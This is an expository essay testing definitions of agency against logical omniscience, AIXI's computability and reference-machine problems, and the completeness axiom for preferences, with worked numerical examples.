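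Daniel Garber took up logical omniscience in 1983 because of a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the drift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But their credence in the drift was already about 1, and learning something you are certain of changes no credences. The philosopher Clark Glymour had used the example to argue that Bayesians can't explain how old evidence supports a new theory.

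Garber answered that Einstein had learned that the theory implies the drift, a fact of logic that an omniscient reasoner would have known all along. Garber therefore treated "the theory implies the drift" as one more true-or-false sentence, with no internal structure from which the reasoner could work out whether it is true. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in the theory, and gives the implication a probability of 0.5 if the theory is true and 0.25 if it is false. The physicist's credence in the implication is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. When the physicist learns that the implication holds, their credence in the theory rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33.

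Garber's reasoner still knows every truth of the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", but a program with a few hundred weighted rows can do that. The weakness is that the result depends on the choice of numbers. Coherence also allows 0.25 in both places, and the discovery would then leave the theory at 0.2. So Garber showed how a logical discovery can support a theory, but not that it must.

### Four repairs in epistemic logic

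Logicians have worked on the same problem in Hintikka's model. Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches, each of which changes the condition for knowing a sentence:

| Approach | The agent knows a sentence when | How someone can fail to know that 1,003 isn't prime |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | it is on the list of what the agent knows | The list leaves it out |
| Awareness | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | The question has never occurred to them |
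| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "yes" to it | The algorithm gives up and answers "?" |
| Impossible worlds | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, including worlds that break the laws of logic | They consider a world where 1,003 is prime |

All four approaches remove logical omniscience, but without further restrictions they also remove every other constraint on what an agent knows. Halpern and Pucella give a theorem, which others had proved before them, that for any finite set of sentences each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the impossible-worlds approach, the agent in such a model considers just one world, in which the chosen sentences are true and no others are. An agent can therefore know "it is raining", "it is not raining" and "17 is even" all at once, or know nothing if the set is empty.

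No general law about knowledge therefore holds in these models. If a definition of agency requires only that some model with impossible worlds fits the system's beliefs, every system meets it. Such a definition is trivial in the same way as the one under which the twitching creature maximises a utility function made to fit its twitches.

An obvious restriction is that at least one of the worlds the agent considers possible must obey the laws of logic. Halpern and Pucella show that in the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches this brings back one constraint, that the things an agent knows can't contradict one another. An agent in these restricted models can therefore overlook consequences of what it knows, but can't be mistaken about them. For example, someone may know that the shop shuts on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday without concluding that the shop is shut, but they can't also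 believe that it is open.

That is still a lot to require of real systems. Most people probably hold some conflicting beliefs, and checking whether 300 complicated beliefs conflict is an NP-complete problem. The restriction makes no difference to the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, where knowledge doesn't depend on which worlds the agent considers.

Algorithmic knowledge is probably the most useful of the four for judging a real system, because someone can examine and time the algorithm. Halpern and Pucella single out *sound* algorithms, whose "yes" answers are always right according to the original model. Soundness alone doesn't separate a person from a thermostat, since an algorithm that answers "?" to everything is sound. A definition would also have to state which questions the system must answer, and how quickly.

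### Limits on topics, depth and proofs

Researchers have since looked for limits that preserve more of the original logic. Logicians are still developing the awareness approach, as in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025). Kubyshkina and Petrolo's version depends on topics. Their agent can be ignorant of a sentence either because the worlds it considers disagree about the sentence or because it doesn't grasp what the sentence is about. This gives the right answer for William III, who had no concept of nuclear war. But the agent still recognises every logical truth within the topics it grasps, so this version doesn't explain why people who understood what a factor was failed to factor RSA-896.

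*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic in which gathering evidence takes time, memory or energy. The logic distinguishes what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe with the resources it has. This limit on gathering evidence is realistic for a crow or a battery-powered robot, but the π and factoring examples need a limit on reasoning from evidence the agent already has.

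Depth limits do restrict reasoning, but only reasoning about nested knowledge. "Ann knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 2 because one "knows" is inside another. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) give each agent a maximum depth, and an agent can't know any sentence deeper than that. They apply this to a classic puzzle in which several children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows their own state. A lone muddy child sees no other mud and answers at once. If there are two, each works it out when the other doesn't answer the first time. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve the puzzle.

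People plausibly have a limit like this. But a logical truth that mentions nobody's knowledge has depth 0, so even the shallowest agent in this logic knows it, however long its proof. Limiting depth doesn't make reasoning fast either. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) studies an agent that makes plans while reasoning to a depth of at most b. In the worst case, the time required grows like a tower of b + 1 exponentials, so even at depth 1 it can grow like 2^(2^n) for a problem of size n. The time is more manageable when there are few agents and few basic facts.

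Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test based on proof length, which applies to a logic of knowledge rather than to an agent. A logic passes if, whenever "the agent knows F" is valid in it, F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the length of that claim. In Hintikka's logic, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, but the shortest proof of F may be exponentially longer, so the logic fails unless some widely believed conjectures about complexity are false. A logic can pass if each claim includes the agent's justification, as in "the agent knows F for reason t", because a long proof then needs a long t, which makes the claim longer too.

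Counting a sentence as known only if it has a short proof avoids the triviality of unrestricted impossible worlds, because the agent still needs a reason for each thing it knows. But a short proof can be very hard to find. Any computer can instantly prove that "RSA-896 has a factor between 6.3 × 10^134 and 6.4 × 10^134" with a single division, although finding the divisor took 30 GPU-years. A definition meant for real systems therefore has to limit the time an agent spends searching for a proof as well as the proof's length.

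## Applying the test to AIXI

Logical omniscience is a condition on beliefs, and AIXI adds a condition on actions. After every history, the system must take an action with the highest expected reward, averaged over every environment that a program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this defines the agent completely once someone fixes its lifetime, its possible actions and observations, and the computer that runs the programs. No program can meet the definition if the computer is fixed, but if the choice of computer is left free, a rock can meet it over any finite lifetime.

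### The formula

Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI, which lives for m steps, in one line. At step k it takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a is an action, o an observation and r a reward. An observation and its reward together make up a *percept*. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum covers every program q that would return exactly these percepts in response to these actions. A fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*, runs the programs. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less. The weighted collection of all programs is the *universal mixture*.
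- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating max and Σ do the planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return next, and each max picks the best action in light of what it returned.

AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because a program that conflicts with the history drops out of the last sum. The formula includes only deterministic programs, but it also covers random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

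### Two environments and two buttons

Suppose there are only two programs, and the agent can press left or right.

| Environment | Left pays | Right pays | Program length | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| B | ½ | 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 |

If the agent has one press left, the left button pays ½ and the right button pays 1/3 on average, so AIXI presses left.

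With three presses left, pressing left every time earns 1½. Pressing right first reveals which environment this is. In A, that press earns nothing, and two presses on the left button then earn 1. In B, it earns 1, and two more presses on the right bring the total to 3. The expected total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3, so AIXI presses right, even though left would earn more on average on the first press. Pressing right first is better only because the later choices can depend on what the first press earned. An agent that had to fix all three presses in advance could expect at most 1½.

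With two presses remaining, the two buttons are equally good first presses, because pressing left twice earns 1 and pressing right first earns 2/3 × ½ + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

### Why no program is AIXI

The full mixture contains infinitely many programs. We can estimate the probability it gives to a history by running all the programs in parallel and adding each program's weight when it finishes printing that history. The estimate can only rise, but we cannot tell when it has stopped rising.

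*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contains a short proof that no program can compute the mixture exactly. If one could, another program could use it to print whichever of 0 and 1 the mixture made less likely at each step. The probability of the printed sequence would at least halve with each digit, so after 20 digits it would be below one in a million. But the printing program is itself in the mixture, so the probability of its output can't fall below the program's weight. If that weight is one in a million, the first 20 digits already give a contradiction.

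AIXI's actions are uncomputable for a similar reason. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, adapt the trick behind the two-button environment, in which a copy of a policy is used against it:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. Build an environment that pays 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and 1 at every step from its first departure onwards.
2. This environment is computable, so it has some fixed weight in the mixture, say 0.001.
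3. AIXI follows its own policy and earns nothing. It learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, so its expected reward sinks towards 0.
4. Once the expected reward is below 0.001, departing from the policy is worth more, because the environment in step 1 fits everything that has happened and would pay 1 from then on. AIXI would therefore depart, so the program didn't compute its policy after all.

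The proof works for every reference machine. AIXI therefore fails the test on the ground of uncomputability.

### How far from computable

Leike and Hutter also measured how badly AIXI fails, using the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts problems into levels by how uncomputable they are. Level Δ1 contains the computable problems. Level Δ2 contains the limit computable problems, which are exactly those a program could solve with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether an ordinary program halts. Level Δ3 uses a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, and Δ4 uses a stronger one still.

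The levels also correspond to how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in a question. The question "Is there a step at which this program stops?" is limit computable. The question "For every input, is there a step at which this program stops?" is in Δ3 but not Δ2, so no program can make successive guesses that always settle on the right answer.

The table gives the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter could place each version of AIXI. In the last row the agent already knows its environment, which never ends.

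| Version | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| Endless life, original value function | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| Endless life, corrected value function | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| Known environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |

With an infinite lifetime and the original value function, AIXI is not limit computable for at least some reference machines, even if it only has to be nearly optimal. This contradicts Hutter's earlier description of AIXI as limit computable. The proofs don't settle whether exact AIXI with a finite lifetime is limit computable. As the last row shows, an ordinary program can act nearly optimally in a computable environment that it knows, so much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment.

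### Ties, and environments that end

Each entry in the left-hand column is one level higher than the entry to its right because of ties. In the toy example with two presses left, both buttons are worth 1, and we can see the tie because there are only two programs. With the full mixture, the values are limits of estimates that keep changing as more programs produce output. The estimates might be 1.01 for left and 0.99 for right, later 0.999 and 1.001, and so on. Both converge to 1, but the lead keeps changing, so choosing the button with the higher estimate never settles on one button.

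Detecting a tie between actions is harder than breaking one, which takes only a rule such as "press left". An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can ignore differences smaller than that margin. The margin can shrink towards 0 over time, so this is a small concession.

The original value function adds another level because some environments end. Some programs halt, or loop forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can filter them all out. When the mixture includes them, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1.

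The original value function adds up the rewards to some future step, weights the total by the probability that the environment lasts that long, and takes the limit as that step goes to infinity. A reward therefore counts only if the environment goes on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example where this leads AIXI to make a bad choice between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. The original value function assigns the first button a value of 0, so AIXI presses the second and receives a hundredth as much reward.

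To use this function, an agent must determine whether an environment goes on forever, meaning that its program eventually prints a percept for every step. This has the same form as asking whether a program halts on every input. The corrected function counts each reward when it arrives. Because rewards can't be negative here, looking further ahead can only raise the total, so the extra level disappears. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 thesis, also found that the corrected version has better computability properties.

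Counting rewards as they arrive treats the end of the environment as the agent's death, with no reward afterwards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two buttons. Each press of the safe button gives a reward of 1. Each press of the risky button gives a reward of 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. The expected total is then 1 for always pressing the safe button and 2/3 for always pressing the risky one.

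The same paper argues that the missing probability could equally well represent ignorance. A program that stops printing may only have stopped making predictions, while the world carries on and the agent doesn't know what comes next. A cautious agent could then assume the worst, which in this example is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the only rewards are 1 and 2. Always pressing the risky button is then worth 4/3, which reverses the ranking of the two buttons. "Highest expected reward" therefore leaves open a parameter that isn't obvious from the formula.

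### A table for each lifetime

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a finite lifetime is not computable, even though there is a computable optimal policy for any given finite lifetime. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons ten times, and each press gives a reward of 0 or 1. A policy is then a table with an action for every sequence of rewards so far, which takes 1,023 entries. There are finitely many such tables, so at least one of them is optimal. An ordinary program can store this table and look up each action, so the optimal policy is computable. The same argument works for any other finite lifetime.

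Both statements are true because they order the quantifiers differently. For every lifetime there is a program that acts optimally, but no single program can take any lifetime as input and return an optimal policy for it. Storing the table for one lifetime is not a general method, just as storing the factors of RSA-896 was not a general method for factoring. Leike and Hutter therefore classify finite-lifetime AIXI as a function from lifetimes to policies.

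A table can also come close to AIXI over an infinite lifetime. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, rewards after step 20 carry less than a millionth of the total weight. With two possible percepts, a table of AIXI's actions for the first 20 steps needs about a million entries, and its score is within a millionth of AIXI's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses this argument to prove that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

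The argument proves that a good table exists but doesn't show how to fill it in. If agency were defined as "acts as AIXI would for its first ten steps", a system could satisfy the definition by luck, but no single method could confirm this for ten steps and also work for every other lifetime. The definition has to specify whether the lifetime is fixed, because that determines whether the definition is unsatisfiable or just very hard to check.

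### A world with AIXI in it

Even if someone used an oracle to build AIXI, it would have no correct hypothesis about the world it was in. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

AIXI therefore can't consider itself part of its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that it can't consider other AIXI agents part of it either. If two AIXI agents played chess, each would lack the true hypothesis about its opponent.

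This is a failure of containment, and it persists when a computable program replaces AIXI. An approximation that runs every candidate program for a million steps takes far more than a million steps itself, so it isn't one of its own candidates.

When Hutter calls AIXI "embedded" in its environment, he means only that the two exchange actions and percepts. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. He imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level. The robot could learn that a low battery leads to low reward, but none of its hypotheses would describe the battery as powering the computation that chooses its actions.

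Some repairs, such as reflective AIXI and the framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), widen the set of hypotheses to include agents like AIXI. A more direct approach keeps the universal mixture and also applies it to the agent's own actions.

### Joint AIXI

Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts. *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter define, uses a single universal mixture to predict both actions and percepts, as if one program had produced the whole sequence. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about future percepts, because each action increases the weight of the programs that predicted it. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, but nobody had proved it.

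Wyeth and Hutter applied the test in an environment where the agent enters 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them, and in the proof an adversary chooses them. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the mixture assigns to the next reward being a copy never becomes reliably high, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies falls to 0. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, the probability of the whole run never falls below a fixed positive number.

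The proof relies on Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, who studied sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before it. They remark that any child would quickly spot the pattern. The mixture's difficulty is that it always gives some probability to the sequence ending, and an adversary can make that probability very large:

- Whenever one of the two possible next digits still has a sizeable probability, add the other digit to the sequence.
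- Each addition uses up some of the mixture's probability, so the process must stop. It stops at a string after which neither digit has a sizeable probability.
- The string itself is not especially improbable, because a short recipe describes it. Nearly all of its probability must therefore go to the sequence ending there.
- Join many such strings together and write every digit twice, so that the copying pattern holds throughout.

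So the mixture gives the wrong digit little probability. Suppose it gives 0.3 to the correct copy, 0.001 to the wrong digit and 0.699 to the sequence ending. *Normalising* rescales the probabilities of the two digits to add up to 1, which raises the correct copy to 0.3 ÷ 0.301, or about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts any pattern of this kind that a program can compute, however irregular the digits in between. They also note that even without normalising, the probability of the correct copy stays above some fixed level, so the mixture can still be used to choose the right digit.

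Wyeth and Hutter extend the positive result to agents. With normalisation, joint AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks. They suspect the result doesn't hold for random environments, but this is an open problem.

Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave, because it chooses its own actions and may never choose the sequence that causes the trouble. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments. Good predictions about the actions it takes wouldn't guarantee this, since it might never try better ones. Ordinary AIXI can also fail to try better actions, and with an unlucky reference machine this problem can be extreme.

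### How any policy can be an AIXI

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

One of its examples is a machine that scrambles the agent's actions. Every program for this machine starts with a string of m binary digits, one for each step of the agent's life, and a 1 swaps the two buttons at that step. The 2^m strings all have the same length and therefore the same weight. For every program in which the left button gives a reward at some step, there is another of equal weight in which the right button gives it instead. The two buttons are therefore worth the same at every step, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this weighting the *indifference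 prior*.

Their *dogmatic prior* goes further and makes one chosen policy the only optimal one. Take the policy "always press left", with average rewards between 0 and 1, and choose a small number such as 0.01. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Start from any universal mixture, the old mixture.
2. Define an environment called hell. As long as the agent presses left, hell returns percepts with the same probabilities as the old mixture. After a single press on the right, it pays 0 forever.
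3. Make a new mixture that gives hell a weight of 0.5 and the old mixture a weight of 0.005. Every environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is universal too.
4. While the agent keeps pressing left, hell and the old mixture make the same predictions. No observation can favour either of them, so their shares stay at about 99% and 1%.
5. Pressing left is worth the same in both. Suppose this is more than 0.01.
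6. Pressing right is worth 0 in hell and at most 1 in the old mixture. The average is at most 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.0099, so pressing left is better.

An AIXI with this prior never presses right, so it never gets evidence about whether hell is real. It gives up the policy only if the expected reward from pressing left drops to about 0.01, when it has little to lose.

Over a finite lifetime, even that exception can be removed. There are only finitely many histories, and the expected reward from following the policy is above 0 after each of them, so we can replace 0.01 with a positive number smaller than all of these rewards. The chosen policy is then the only optimal one for the agent's whole life. This works for every policy, because any policy over a finite lifetime is a finite table, so even a rock is an AIXI for a suitable reference machine if lying still counts as an action.

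The resulting agents can be very bad at simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third digit right. It will keep earning an average of 1/3 per digit, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward succeeds at this task, so the damage depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

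### Which machines are reasonable?

Hutter allows "any reasonable" reference machine, but it is hard to say what makes the machines in these examples unreasonable. One proposal requires short translations between the chosen machine and a standard one, where a translation is a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. The scrambling machine does poorly on this requirement because running the standard machine's programs on it takes m extra bits, and m is large for a long-lived agent. But the dogmatic machine takes only seven extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short because "always press left" is a simple policy. The proposal also depends on a standard machine, and how to choose one was the original problem.

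Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a standard machine by weighting each machine according to how easily the others can simulate it. He wanted weights that stay the same when the calculation is repeated, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports that none exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that averages over machines. If the average includes all the universal machines, it yields the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, so averaging doesn't exclude the bad priors. A natural class of machines, if there is one, would have to restrict the weights in some further way.

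Every policy is Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality on every universal Turing machine is no defence of it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves this using "buddy environments", which are computable even when the policy isn't, because building one takes only a single history and the policy's action there. These environments also have only finitely many states, so every policy would still be Pareto optimal if the definition were limited to much simpler worlds.

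Averaging an agent's rewards over all environments, weighted by the universal mixture, separates good policies from bad ones, and AIXI gets the highest score. However, the weights depend on the reference machine, and for some machines a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI. For every reference machine, AIXI has the useful property that it learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes. The dogmatic AIXI also has this property, since it learns to predict accurately what happens when it presses left.

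## Applying the test to complete preferences

AIXI receives its rewards as numbers, so it never has to work out which of two outcomes it prefers. In a definition based on expected utility, the numbers have to come from the system's own preferences, and a single utility function can represent those preferences only if they are complete. A very short program can have complete preferences. People probably don't have complete preferences in one common sense of "prefer", although almost everything does in another sense.

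### What the axiom requires

*Completeness* requires that for any two options x and y, the agent ranks x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. In *Rationality*, a chapter on consumer choice, an agent offered an apple or a banana, or a Mercedes or a BMW, always prefers one or is indifferent. The axiom rules out having no ranking between two options, which is different from ranking them as equal.

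A single utility function can't represent such a gap, because it gives every option a number, and no pair of numbers means "not ranked".

Completeness does not require the ranking to be sensible. An agent that considers all options equally good satisfies it and the other three axioms, with a utility function that assigns 0 to everything. This agent computes nothing and has no model of the world, so completeness alone can't fail the test because of uncomputability or containment.

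Ranking every pair of options is uncomputable only if the ranking must also be correct. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if a given program ever stops, and another pays 50p whatever happens. A system that always preferred the ticket that pays more would solve the halting problem, but a system that values every ticket of the first kind at 30p can rank every pair without solving it. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) describes a milder case, in which a holding company tells investors that its profits will be high if a certain route-planning puzzle has a short enough solution. In both cases, the difficulty is again logical omniscience.

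### Fifty facts about a flat

The most obvious objection to completeness is the number of pairs. Suppose someone describes flats by 50 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether there is a lift or a balcony. There are 2^50 possible flats, or about 10^15, and about 6 × 10^29 pairs. Comparing every pair at a billion comparisons a second would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Storing one bit for each pair would take about 600 million times Lloyd's estimate of all the computer memory in the world in 2001.

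A few lines of code avoid this apparent failure on resources. The code gives each attribute a whole-number weight, such as 30 for a lift, 12 for a balcony and −20 for a main road outside, and scores a flat by adding up the weights of the attributes it has. Fifty weights are enough to rank every pair of flats, including ties. They also rank gambles, because the expected score of an uncertain flat is the sum of each weight times the probability that the flat has that attribute.

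A rule that adds up a separate score for each attribute ignores interactions, such as a lift mattering more on the sixth floor than on the ground floor. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) studies utility functions that are sums of small parts, each covering a few attributes, with overlaps allowed. A part that covers three yes-or-no attributes needs eight numbers, one for each combination, so 30 such parts need only 240. Not every utility function can be split this way, because the attributes have to be independent of one another in certain ways.

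Even a ranking with no pattern would fit in a large data centre, because a system can store each flat's position in the ranking instead of a verdict on each pair. This takes 50 bits per flat, or about 7 petabytes in total, so the number of pairs overstates the storage needed.

### Comparing two options and finding the best one

Computational limits matter more when a system has to find the best of many options. Camara studies an agent that makes many decisions at once, like a shopper in a large supermarket. With two choices for each of n products, the shopper can fill the trolley in 2^n ways, although the list of products has only n entries. Camara calls a way of choosing *tractable* if an ordinary program can carry it out in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the menu's description.

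The simplest result covers cases in which the decisions are interchangeable, as when a pound from one investment is as good as a pound from another. If P ≠ NP, an agent can tractably maximise expected utility in such cases only if its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. It then behaves as if it made each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. An investor who cares only about total income can meet this condition only by being indifferent to risk.

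The proof turns a hard puzzle into a menu of lotteries. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of demands, such as "switch 1 up or switch 4 down", and the goal is to set the switches to meet as many demands as possible. No program can do this in polynomial time unless P = NP. Suppose someone will draw one demand at random. For each switch, the agent takes either an "up" ticket, which wins a piece of fruit if the drawn demand includes that switch being up, or a "down" ticket, which wins one if it includes that switch being down. The agent can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so it wants at least one winning ticket. Its chance of getting one is exactly the share of demands its choices meet, so an agent that always picked the best tickets would solve the puzzle. Camara proves that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate terms.

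However, this agent can easily compare any two sets of tickets by working out the chance of winning with each. Camara notes that a menu of three lotteries is also easy, because a program can evaluate all three. The agent's preferences are complete, but it can't quickly find the option it prefers to all the others. Camara's results therefore count against including "maximises expected utility" in a definition, not against including completeness.

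Without symmetry, the agent can take some interactions into account. In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses a city to live in and how much of various products to buy. Petrol is worth more in Los Angeles and snow boots are worth more in Chicago, but the products don't affect one another's value directly. The person can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities.

Camara's general condition, *Hadwiger separability*, concerns a network in which two decisions are linked if the value of one depends on the other. The condition limits the largest fully linked cluster that can be formed by deleting decisions and merging linked ones. The size of that cluster must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Assuming a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, maximisation is tractable only if this condition holds. Camara also proves a partial converse, that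 the condition is sufficient if the agent can make each decision independently and its program gets some extra information for each menu size.

An agent whose aims don't meet the condition may do better by breaking the axioms. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total winnings. We can adapt a menu from Camara's proof and give this agent 100 choices between two tickets on a wheel with 102 slots. In each choice, one ticket pays £1 on a slot that no other ticket uses, and the other pays £1 on either of two slots that stay the same across all 100 choices.

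An agent that judges each ticket separately always takes the shared slots, because the odds are twice as good. It wins £100 with probability 2/102 and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.2. A *greedy* agent makes the choices in order, considering the tickets it already holds but ignoring later ones. It takes the shared slots once and a new slot every time after that, so it wins £1 on 101 of the 102 slots, for an expected utility of about 0.99.

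With more choices, the first agent's share of the best possible result shrinks towards 0. Camara shows that for aims like this one, no tractable way of choosing that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed share, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy rule guarantees at least half, but it breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier choices absolute priority over later ones. Another of Camara's rules also does well but can reverse its ranking of two options depending on which other options are available.

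### Picking and comparing

So far "prefers" has meant whatever the program's scores imply. For a person or a crow, the word's meaning is less clear. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, cites a survey that found 30 definitions. Economists mostly equate preference with what someone actually chooses. Other writers use it to mean what someone would choose if asked, or a mental state that causes and explains the choice.

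If preferring x to y just means picking x when offered both, any device that always picks something has complete preferences. A thermostat that must have the heater either on or off always picks one, and a machine that tosses a coin over every pair also always picks. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, count an agent as indifferent if it picks x on one occasion and y on another, so the coin-tossing machine will eventually count as indifferent between all options. Its behaviour then fits a utility function that assigns 0 to everything. The axiom isn't quite trivial, because it still excludes a program that crashes on some pairs. Nishimura and Ok leave out agents that refuse to choose, because they assume that an agent picks something from every pair.

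Their own model gives each agent two rankings. One records what the agent picks, and is complete but may contain cycles. The other contains only the comparisons the agent is sure of, such as $10 over $5. It is transitive, meaning that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. But it may leave some pairs unranked, such as two complicated gambles.

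The two rankings can differ a lot in a bank whose three directors vote on plans A, B and C:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

The board picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are complete but circular. If the board ranks one plan above another only when all the directors agree, its preferences are no longer circular, but it can't rank any two of the plans. Mandler (2001) states a similar trade-off in the title *A difficult choice in preference theory: rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both*.

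### Two careers and a thousand dollars

If preference is a settled comparison of value, completeness is much more demanding. The best-known reason to think that people don't satisfy it is the *small-improvement argument*. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, asks us to imagine someone choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. The argument then runs as follows:

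1. Law isn't better than philosophy, and philosophy isn't better than law.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with an extra $1,000 still isn't better than philosophy. The choice is just as hard as before.
4. Suppose law and philosophy were equally good. Anything better than law would then be better than philosophy too, including law with an extra $1,000. That contradicts step 3.
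5. So law is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good.

Step 4 relies on transitivity. Raleigh points out that someone more attached to completeness can accept steps 1 to 3, conclude from completeness that the two careers are equally good, and reject transitivity instead. The argument can't show which axiom to give up, so Raleigh calls it a red herring in the debate about whether rational agents must have complete preferences.

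The objection matters less for testing a definition, because a single utility function requires both axioms. If law and philosophy both have a utility of 7, and the extra $1,000 raises law to 7.01, the improved law career must rank above philosophy. Anyone who sincerely makes the judgements in steps 1 to 3 therefore does not meet the definition, whichever axiom they violate.

A defender of the definition can dispute this reading of the judgements. Raleigh cites the philosopher Donald Regan, who argued that a rational person in this position should conclude only that they are uncertain which career is better. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the case doesn't distinguish options that can't be compared from options for which "better than" is too vague to give an answer. Chang thinks the careers are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", which still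 violates completeness as the axiom defines it. On Regan's view, the person might have a complete ranking they haven't discovered, but the defender then needs evidence for a ranking the person can't report.

In *Hard Cases of Comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) ran what they describe as the first experiments on such cases and found that a significant majority of people violated transitivity. In some cases, though, people didn't regard the options as incomparable, and "on a par" or "roughly equal" fitted the results better. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) found that most people violated transitivity only when the choice was important. So people seem to fail the definition on the ground of absence. But the evidence comes from a few experiments, and nobody has proved that a person couldn't have a settled view on everything.

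### Several utility functions at once

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who introduced the axioms for expected utility, conceded in 1944 that a person might not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. They suggested that utility could then have several dimensions, but didn't work out the details.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind. He looked for a single utility function that agrees with every comparison the agent makes. If the agent prefers x to y, then x has the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, the expected utilities are equal. If the agent doesn't rank the pair, either option may have the higher expected utility, or they may be equal. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by strengthening the assumptions.

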